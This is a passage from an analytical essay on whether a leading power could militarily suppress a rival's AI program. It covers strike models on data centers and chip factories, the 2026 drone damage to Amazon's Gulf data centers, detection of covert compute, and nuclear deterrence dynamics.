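Even the strikes in the last row only delay the rival, which falls short of denial. The lag levels off at about five years because the attacker is destroying a fixed share of a growing supply. To maintain that share, it has to destroy 2.5 times as many chips each year as the year before. To stop the rival's stock from growing at all, it would also have to raise the share until almost no new chips survived. The rival's industry might collapse under these attacks, which would make the attacker's task easier than the table suggests.

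### Pooling the surviving chips

A country at war could also make better use of its remaining chips. Before an attack, its compute is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers. In the model, the government gives the leading company nine tenths of all surviving and future compute, and the company uses all of it for AI research and training. If the government does this in the same month as the combined attack on data centers and factories, the change almost cancels the delay caused by the attack.

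Suppose the leading company starts with 20 percent of the country's compute. The author assumes that such a company would normally use 37 percent of its compute to serve customers, leaving about 12.6 percent of the national total for research. If an attack then destroys 90 percent of the country's chips and the government gives the company nine tenths of the rest, the company has 9 percent of the old total for research. The country's most dangerous project has then lost only 29 percent of its compute.

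Under the same assumptions, an attack that destroyed less than 86 percent of the country's compute would leave the project with more compute than it had before the attack. The author warns that if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it could alarm Washington so much that the leading American company ended up with more compute than before.

Pooling the surviving chips would be harder in practice. An attacker that hit the largest sites first would leave mostly smaller ones, and chips scattered around the country are less useful for one huge training run than for many separate experiments. Engineers could not move the chips into just any empty building. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, racks of AI chips that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and operators would have to rebuild older data centers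 to house them. Pooling would also hurt the businesses that lost their computing, although a government might disregard that harm after being bombed.

A country can also gain from pooling only once. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will combine its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match American ones. If China had already done this, it would have little left to pool after an attack, and its best project would depend on a few conspicuous sites. The United States could gain more from pooling because several rival companies hold its chips. China's government could probably seize private compute faster, but an American president would have strong public support for seizing it after a strike on Virginia or Texas.

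### Early strikes and late evidence

Attacks on factories work best early, while most of the chips that matter have yet to be made. If a country's chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year and it is two years from superintelligence, 84 percent of the chips it will own by then do not exist yet. If it is six months away, only 37 percent have yet to be made, so the attacker has to find and destroy chips already in use. An early attacker also has fewer data centers to hit.

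But a government that attacks early has the least evidence that an attack is necessary. It would have to start a major war on the basis of a forecast, and experts disagree about when or whether superintelligence will arrive. In the model, attacks on factories lose much of their value around the time AI systems become powerful enough to convince skeptics. Lyndon Johnson's advisers faced a milder version of this problem in 1964, when they knew that China was close to a bomb but not how much it would matter.

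A leading power bent on permanent suppression could treat every large AI project as a threat instead of waiting for evidence. It would then attack when strikes would delay its rival the longest. But the rival might never have built anything dangerous, so the leading power would have trouble persuading allies or its own citizens that the war was necessary.

### Why China has the weaker hand

China is more exposed to such strikes than the United States. The United States has many more chips at many more sites, and China's armed forces are much less able than America's to attack targets across an ocean. China also relies on chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, legally imported or smuggled, so destroying TSMC's factories would slow its own AI program as well as America's. The author thinks Washington would probably strike back in kind, leaving China further behind than before.

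China could not avoid this problem by capturing the factories, which depend on too many foreign suppliers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said nobody could run them after an invasion (cited in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, 2023).

An American attack on China would involve fewer targets and could leave Taiwan alone, but it would still be extremely difficult. The United States could make the damage last longer by combining the attack with export controls. If controls held the growth of China's chip stock to 1.5-fold a year, China would need about 19 months to recover from losing 90 percent of its chips, compared with eight months at 2.5-fold growth. A blockade of Chinese ports might slow the recovery further.

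If China took the lead in AI, it would have more trouble suppressing the United States by force than the United States would have suppressing China. That could change if China built its own advanced chip factories and a military that could reach American data centers. China would then lose less if TSMC were destroyed, while American companies would depend on TSMC as much as ever.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

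The best public evidence of how long a bombed data center takes to recover comes from the three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and one landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

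Amazon divides each region of its cloud service into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. But on March 3 two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired, The Nation Thailand reported. Damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what the backup systems could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

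Amazon warned at the time that it expected recovery "to be prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Six months later, on September 15, it told customers that it could not restore data they had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date, promising only an update "in the coming months".

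| Date in 2026 | State of the Gulf sites |
|---|---|
| March 1–3 | Drones damage three sites, and two of three zones in the Emirates are badly impaired |
| Later in March | The Bahrain region suffers another disruption |
| September 15 | Bahrain is effectively offline, and data in one Emirati zone is lost |

Recovery has therefore taken more than six months, which is consistent with an American security chief's estimate to the Harris brothers that repairs after sabotage would take six months to a year. The comparison is imperfect because repair crews in the Gulf worked under the threat of more attacks, which would have slowed them. But these sites mainly provided ordinary cloud services, and the power and cooling systems of a large AI training site could take longer to replace.

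Even so, the loss barely affected Amazon's total capacity. Most customers moved their work to other regions using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and it announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana around the time it gave up on the lost data. The drones disabled particular buildings for a long time while Amazon kept adding capacity elsewhere, much as the strike model would predict.

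The attacks did more to discourage new construction in the Gulf. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt data center complex in Abu Dhabi. By September it had still not signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), although the war may not be the only reason. The Emirates were also considering underground sites, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But Modern War Institute reported in June that cheap energy was still drawing investment to large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

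### Where the estimates could be wrong

The model assumes that the defender keeps building on schedule. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers would hesitate to finance billion-dollar targets, and treats the results as applying to a government that pays whatever is necessary to continue. A government probably would pay if it thought AI was worth a war. If it did not think so, or if it needed the money for its army, the delay could be much longer than in the model.

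Growth might also slow for lack of electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes serious difficulties in adding enough American power generation to sustain the growth of AI data centers. If the stock of chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, a single large attack would set the United States back more than twice as long as it would at 2.5-fold growth.

The forecasts of automated research are even less certain. The model's three-year limit for late attacks depends on AI speeding up its own development enough for a country with few chips to keep advancing quickly. If AI speeds up research less than expected, the missing chips and the attack would matter for longer. The estimated range of one to five years is a rough guide, since nobody has observed the process being modeled.

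The model favors the attacker in one respect. It takes the share of compute destroyed as an input, so it leaves out missiles that miss or are intercepted and sites the attacker fails to find. A single campus may also have several separate buildings and grid connections, all of which the attacker might have to hit. The model assumes the attacker destroys 90 percent of a great power's chips, which would be extraordinarily difficult.

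### Targets outside the model

The model covers only attacks on chips and the plants that make them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition, points out that a state could also attack a rival's power supply, water, data or workers. Some of these attacks could gain the attacker more time than the model predicts.

The model's most obvious omission is electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centers and found that the time needed to get power affects their profits more than energy prices or tax breaks do. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. An attacker that destroyed large transformers or gas turbines could leave new chips unused in warehouses, although the defender might divert electricity from other industries. Such an attack could also cut power to homes and hospitals,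 which would kill civilians and make retaliation more likely.

Attacking the companies that supply chip factories might have the longest-lasting effect. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* notes that some lithography tools and optical parts come from specialists at single locations, and that rebuilding after a war could take many years. TSMC could not easily replace its factories if ASML's were destroyed. But ASML's factories are in the Netherlands, a NATO member, and supply America's allies. The United States would have no reason to destroy them, and China would be attacking a nuclear-armed alliance. An American campaign would more plausibly target China's own toolmakers, since losing them would delay China's effort to do without foreign machines.

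Killing researchers would probably set a rival back less than destroying its data centers and chip factories. Thousands of people know how to train large models, and the assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists had little visible effect on Iran's production of enriched uranium. Attacks on staff would also push the survivors into protected government laboratories.

*AI Sovereignty* suggests that a foreign state could also slow construction by using propaganda to inflame local opposition to data centers and to the power and water projects that serve them. This would work better against a democracy, where residents can block a project through elections or lawsuits, than against an autocracy that can ignore its residents. Propaganda would be far less likely than strikes to start a war, but it could only delay new sites and would leave existing ones running.

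The model also treats every month of delay as equally valuable, which the author doubts. A country that has been bombed is likely to move its AI work into fortified sites under military control and concentrate on weapons that could prevent another attack. An attacker that wanted time to make AI safer or negotiate a treaty would have made both harder. If it only wanted to stay ahead, it would have gained a few years, but against a rival preparing for the next strike.

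## How large an AI program a state could hide

An attacker can only destroy the data centers it has found. A covert program, meaning one whose existence, size or location a state hides from foreign intelligence, could therefore survive a campaign that destroyed everything else. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of it. That range assumes an agreement with audits and inspectors, which a leader suppressing an unwilling rival would not have.

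### Signs of a large program

The search for a covert program can start with chip sales, because few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI has identified data centers holding only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

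Records are much less useful once chips enter the black market. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works with public records, found 50 shipments of Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million and contained perhaps 500 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China is more than a thousand times larger.

Investigators can also look for the buildings that house AI chips. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is easier to recognize than the computers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller facilities are harder to detect this way.

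| Size of facility | Power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The test included only a few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide the data centers in the test. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

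A large program also needs many people. Developers listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025). Those lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centers. Anyone working on a hidden program might reveal it, and people would notice if the most skilled researchers left to work in secret. MIRI argues that so few people know how to build leading models that governments could make it hard for a covert project to recruit them.

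That argument is stronger against a small state or a criminal group than against China, which already employs many of the world's best AI researchers. The government could give them secret work without changing their employer or address. Staff will also become a weaker clue to a hidden program as AI systems take over more of the research. A covert program would still need people to build its data centers and technicians to deal with failures. At the failure rate Meta had while training Llama 3, 500,000 hidden H100s would have about 240 failures a day.

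### Hiding chips among factories

A state could hide its chips inside a business that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many American sites could provide such cover, assuming that hidden chips would stand out unless the host used at least five times as much power as the chips. Only about fifty industrial sites could hide 20,000 H100s, mostly refineries, chemical plants, steel mills and other heavily documented businesses. Fewer than a thousand sites could hide about 2,000 H100s, and some 235,000 could hide 16.

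Smaller sites have more possible hosts, but the program also needs more of them. If *k* of *N* possible hosts contain hidden chips, and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one hidden site is roughly

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*.

The table applies this to a program of 500,000 H100s, using Parshall's counts of possible hosts.

| Chips per site | Possible US hosts | Sites needed | Visits for a 95% chance of finding one |
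|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | About 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 2,048 | Just under 1,000 | 244 | 11 |
| 16 | About 235,000 | 31,250 | 21 |

A program this large would be almost impossible to hide from inspectors who could go anywhere and always recognized what they saw. A much smaller program would be harder to find. Parshall calculates that inspectors would need about 2,650 visits a year to find one of 131 small sites within two years. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 a year.

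Utilities have found hidden loads by comparing the electricity entering each part of a network with the amount customers' meters record. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, used this method to find illegal cannabis growers, who by the early 2010s were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at up to 4,000 sites. A typical site used about as much power as 16 AI chips with their cooling. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

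But BC Hydro owned the network it was searching. Parshall's results apply to a government looking for private cheats within its own borders, using meters it trusts. A government hiding its own program could falsify the meter readings, build a dedicated power plant or put the chips on a military base. China also has more heavy industry than the United States, so it has more places where another 30 megawatts would attract little attention.

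A leader planning to use force would also need to find far more than one site. One secret data center is enough to prove that a rival has cheated on an agreement, but bombing one of 244 sites would destroy only 0.4 percent of the hidden chips and warn the rival to hide the others better.

A state could bury its data centers, but they would still need power and have to release heat. Baker and colleagues note that unusual construction also involves more accomplices. Few companies know how to build an underwater data center, for example, so hiring one would create new opportunities for leaks.

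### Training across many sites

Covert sites would be less useful if each could train only a small model. In ordinary training, chips exchange data so often that developers want them all in one place. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy of the model for a while and then share a compressed summary of what it has learned, so the sites can use ordinary internet connections.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread over many small sites. At a moderate scale, they cost about three times as much as training in one place, and the extra cost grew sharply as the number of sites increased. That might deter a company, but a government that considered AI vital to its survival would probably pay. It could also reduce the extra cost by using fewer, larger sites than the private rule-breakers Rahman modeled.

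These results go well beyond what developers have publicly done. The largest public run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters, using roughly a hundredth of the computing that Rahman thinks such methods could handle. Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size, so the method works at that scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could lose their visible physical signs within a decade.

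Watching internet traffic would not help much, because operators can encrypt their data and make its volume look ordinary. Rahman expects better results from tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and traditional spying. These methods work no matter how many buildings the chips are spread across.

### The Plan A estimate

In the scenario *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each side puts its chips in data centers that the other can audit. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), these sites would hold 98.5 percent of all chips.

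The estimate of hidden chips assumes that China competently diverts them starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies for catching it. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the estimate's 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

The plan's median size for a covert project is about 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 percent of the world's total, before any allowance for the project being detected. One branch of the story assumes that China's covert project has only about 500,000. Both figures are inside the range, but they aren't directly comparable.

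The group also thinks the United States would probably detect a project of that size eventually. It expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, mainly because it expects better lie detectors and ways of checking AI systems without revealing their secrets. Neither exists yet in the form the plan needs. Without them, the group would be less confident but would still consider detection likely.

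A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave a rougher estimate, a more than 70 percent chance that spies would uncover a covert project. If that means 70 percent within ten years, the chance is about 11 percent a year. The next table shows the effect of different yearly rates, assuming each rate stays constant.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still hidden after 2 years | After 4.5 years | After 10 years |
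|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 62% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 37% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 20% | 3% |

The chance of detection would probably be highest near the start, when crews are moving chips and fitting out buildings. A project that went undetected for its first year would have fewer new suppliers and workers who could expose it, so these figures may overstate the later risk.

### Searching without consent

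Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", or ways for states to check each other's AI programs. They designed the layers for states that have an agreement, and most would not work without one.

| Layer | What it does | Could a leader use it without the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what a chip has been computing | Hardly, except perhaps in new chips it exports |
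| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange | No, because someone has to install them |
| Sensors in data centers | Measure power use and compare it with declared work | No |
| Whistleblower programs | Protect and reward staff who report cheating | Partly, but without regular contact with staff |
| Interviews | Ask staff about their work and look for contradictions | No |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes |

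A leader acting alone would therefore rely mostly on its intelligence agencies, along with satellite images and public information. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is, and think a small group of carefully vetted people might be able to keep a secret from it. But the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

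If the United States were the leader, it could also require its chip companies to make new chips that confirm their location by answering timed signals from known computers. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would be a warning. The requirement would not cover chips that China already owned or made for itself. If China were the leader, it could not do the same with the American-designed chips in American data centers, and might rely more on spies.

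The think tank IFP, which advises the American government, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, but only one of its four groups of methods is meant to uncover covert projects.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a state could hide from a hostile leader, but a comparison with *Plan A* gives some idea. If China still had 9 percent of the world's computing power in 2029, it would have 18 million H100e. The plan's median of 1.5 million hidden from its auditors would be about 8 percent of that. Without an agreement, China would not have to declare any of its chips. If American intelligence located 90 percent of them, 1.8 million H100e would remain hidden. If it located 70 percent, 5.4 million would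 remain hidden, more than three times the plan's median.

At first, a leader might do better than 70 percent, because companies put most of their chips in a few huge data centers that satellites can easily see. The share would probably fall after the first attack, or even a credible threat of one, because the rival would spread out its chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that states could stockpile chips as soon as they saw restrictions coming, and might refuse inspections of the chips at their military sites.

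Consent also affects whether a state tries to hide anything. Parshall uses a simple rule from the theory of inspections. If a state gains *G* from a covert program that stays hidden and loses *L* if it is caught, it will cheat as long as its chance of being caught is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

When the gain, *G*, equals the loss, *L*, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a covert program. When the gain is 19 times the loss, the chance has to reach 95 percent. A leader that was already bombing every data center it found would have little left to threaten, so *L* would be small. The rival would also believe its independence was at stake, so *G* would be very large. Almost no amount of surveillance would then deter a covert program, and the leader would have to find and destroy it.

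### Better methods and a fixed stock of chips

Even 1.5 million H100e would be a small program in 2029. The world's total of 200 million would be about 133 times larger. But a given number of chips can do more each year as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, the hidden program will reach the level that the whole world's stock allowed at the start after

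ln(133) / ln(*g*) years.

If *g* is 3, that takes about 4.5 years. The answer depends heavily on *g*, which researchers have measured in several ways with very different results.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years with 1.5 million H100e | Years with 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 |

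A threefold fall is still a reasonable central estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares studies of the computing used in training with studies of the falling price of AI answers, and finds that both give about that rate once the price figures are adjusted for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold.

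Higher estimates exist but are less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the rate could be tenfold or more, but says that changing some statistical assumptions could alter the results almost tenfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. The 60-fold figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measured how quickly developers find ways to use less computing power to reach an ability that someone else has already achieved. A follower is in that position, so the figure could be relevant if the follower can learn from the leader.

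A covert program cut off from the rest of the world would improve more slowly. Much of the measured progress seems to come from methods that work best with more computing power, so a program with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two such methods could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that in an extreme case such a program's progress would stop altogether, though its researchers might get better at training small models. The low estimate in the table comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which found progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stayed the same.

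The debate over *Plan A* produced a similar figure for an isolated program. One of the plan's defenders imagined a covert project whose methods became 10 to 100 times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, or about 1.3 to 1.6 times more efficient each year. At that rate, the project would need 11 to 21 years to make up for a 133-fold shortage of chips. A covert project could also learn published methods, so the plan tries to slow the discovery of new ones and lets progress come mainly from adding chips in audited data centers, which the project could not copy.

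The hidden chips would also wear out. If a fifth of them failed each year and the program could not replace them, a threefold yearly gain from better methods would shrink to a 2.4-fold gain overall, and the 4.5 years would become 5.6. Smuggling or domestic production could make up some of the loss, but either could expose the program.

In other ways the simple calculation understates the covert program's strength. No single project uses all the world's chips. If the leading developer had an eighth of them, it would have about 17 times as many as the hidden program. At the threefold rate, the hidden program could match the developer's starting level in 2.6 years. A program that stole a finished model could skip the wait. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, so a hidden stock of a million could run a very large number of copies.

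The calculation also leaves out the leader's own progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, more spending and better methods together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, by the time the hidden program reached the leader's starting level after 4.5 years, the leader's advantage would have grown from 133-fold to about 30,000-fold.

Whether the hidden program matters therefore depends on what the state needs from it. If the state's security depends on staying close to the leader, a covert program of this size would fail, and the leader's suppression would have worked. If some fixed level of ability is enough to design dangerous weapons or automate AI research, the hidden program will eventually reach that level, however far ahead the leader is. An agreement that slowed the leader would keep the gap smaller, but it would also slow the spread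 of methods that the hidden program could copy.

### Missed programs and false alarms

A leader that wanted to find every hidden site would have to investigate many innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many in China. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also use a lot of electricity day and night. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 of those in the United States.

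Suppose a rival has 10,000 sites that could contain AI chips, and 50 of them do, with 10,000 H100e in each. If the leader's analysts catch 90 percent of the hidden sites and wrongly suspect 1 percent of the others, they will flag 45 hidden data centers and about 100 ordinary businesses. With a stricter standard of evidence, they might reduce the false alarms to 10 but catch only half of the hidden sites, leaving 250,000 H100e undetected.

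Inspectors could settle most of these cases with a visit. A leading power without access to the country would have to bomb the suspicious sites, leave them alone, or spend months collecting more intelligence on each. Under the looser standard, two out of three strikes would hit a site with no AI program. Even a correct guess might be hard to prove to allies, because a small data center secretly helping to train a large model can look much like one that isn't.

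The United States underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 war and overestimated it before the 2003 war. With AI, false alarms would be even harder to avoid, because a rival that had given up its AI program completely might be unable to prove it. Barnett says that once other states know a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to show that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the best open models take up only about one terabyte.

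## Using force against a nuclear-armed rival, with or without superhuman AI

Even a leader that had located all of its rival's data centers would have to consider how the rival might retaliate. Unlike Iraq and Iran when they were attacked, China, Russia and the United States could destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons. Researchers who have studied the question tend to think a deliberate war over AI is unlikely, though they expect the danger to grow if governments believe superintelligence is near. A leader that had already built superintelligence might be able to disarm its rival first, which is the main reason to think suppression could last.

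### Is the threat believable?

In 2025 three RAND researchers argued, in reply to the MAIM proposal, that a threat to attack a nuclear power's AI program is not credible. One of them, Mazarr, has since restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That number is debatable, since the strike model described earlier required only several dozen targets. Like other critics of MAIM, Mazarr also doubts that either side would know when to attack, and that objection is harder to dismiss.

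A small attack is easier to threaten than a large one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that nuclear weapons deter large attacks because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. Below some threshold, a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, but nobody knows in advance where that threshold is. Recent wars suggest it is fairly high. In May 2025 India fired missiles at air bases in Pakistan, and in June Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy bombers at airfields deep inside Russia. Neither Pakistan nor Russia used nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and a leading AI power at peace would have much more to lose.

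James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, writes in the same collection that nuclear weapons changed great-power conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions. In a nuclear crisis, each side "bids" by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its nuclear weapons.

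The outcome of a crisis over AI would therefore depend partly on how much the rival valued its AI program. A government would hardly risk nuclear war to protect the program if it saw AI as an ordinary industry, but it might if it expected superintelligence to decide its survival. The leader is also most likely to attack if it expects superintelligence to be that decisive, so alarm about superintelligence could make war more likely without making the rival any more willing to give in.

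Delaney is more optimistic that threats would work. He puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60 percent because he thinks American voters would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But he expects China to offer limits on its own AI in return. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead, he says, the United States would probably escalate. A leading power that tried to suppress its rivals' AI programs would be doing the same thing, so its chance of success should be well below 60 percent.

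A state can try to make its threats more convincing. Mueller mentions making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, and placing valuable facilities near civilians so that attacking the facilities seems more likely to cause escalation. MAIM's supporters instead recommend building data centers far from cities. A rival that feared suppression would have good reason to ignore that advice, and the leader would then have to either kill many civilians or leave some of the largest sites intact.

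### Why a declining state might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states can usually find a deal that each prefers to fighting. Fearon explained in a 1995 article why they may still fail to agree. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can promise to behave well later, but no court can hold it to the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Historians usually cite Germany in 1914, when some generals wanted war before Russia finished rearming.

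Superintelligence would make such promises especially hard to believe. Delaney points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need to fear international pressure. He suggests that the United States could train its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would limit itself this way. Beijing would also have to check that the rule worked, which would be difficult without access to America's most secret models.

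A leader trying to suppress a rival's AI program has the same problem. It might promise to respect the rival's independence if the rival gave up advanced AI. But a rival that complied would fall further behind every year and rely more and more on that promise, so it would have a strong motive to cheat or to fight early.

A simple calculation shows how frightened a government would have to be before it attacked. Suppose that *r* is the chance that its rival will come to dominate it if it does nothing, and *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent this. Let *q* be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and let *D* and *W* be the losses from domination and from nuclear war. Attacking looks better than waiting if

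*q* < *s* × *r* × (*D* / *W*).

If a government thinks domination by its rival would be half as bad as nuclear war and is 40 percent likely, and that an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, the government should accept up to a 10 percent risk that the attack leads to nuclear war. If it becomes 90 percent sure of being dominated, it should accept up to about 22 percent. But strikes on data centers and chip factories would probably delay the rival by only a few years. If that means they have only a 10 percent chance of preventing domination, the acceptable risk in the first case falls to 2 percent. All of these inputs are guesses, and a government in a crisis would also have to guess them.

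Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this logic against Americans who want to race to superintelligence. Those Americans assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. The paper finds only three ways for the United States to avoid that danger:

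- its rivals have not realized how important superintelligence is, in which case there is no need to race them;
- it keeps its project secret, which would be very hard because the project would be so large;
- its rivals think they can win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem, because rivals that could no longer keep up by stealing American research would have more reason to attack.

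The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but many governments may not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The three researchers find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear power from doing something that looks harmless. But both countries might risk war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

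### Would the leader or the follower attack?

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework for judging when states would attack over AGI. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

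According to the newsletter Import AI, the study considers how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever has it first. Import AI notes that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could therefore make them more likely to start a war.

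A state that already had AGI would have seen what AGI could do, and might also have better weapons. But it would have more to lose from an exchange of strikes on AI facilities, which Mueller compares to a chess player trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The state that was behind in the AI race would welcome that trade. A leader with eleven times as much computing power would be risking the more valuable facilities, so it would have to protect its own data centers before attacking.

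Mazarr expects less pressure to attack because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, with no single step letting one state dominate. By most reports, he says, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Gradual progress would probably prevent a sudden panic, but a government that thinks its slow decline is irreversible can still start a preventive war.

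RAND researchers now mostly recommend making attacks less rewarding. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each hides, hardens and spreads out its own facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the US AI industry more resilient, whether or not the United States wins the race. These measures would help prevent war. If China adopted them too, its program would also be much harder to suppress.

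### How a limited strike could grow

Even if an attacker meant only to destroy a few data centers with conventional missiles, the victim would see missiles coming and would not know their targets or whether some were nuclear. To reach sites far inland, the attacker might also have to jam radars, disable air defenses or cut communications. The victim would need these systems to detect and answer a nuclear attack. If its government feared losing its nuclear weapons, it might send its mobile missiles onto the roads and its submarines to sea, which would make them safer but would also look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

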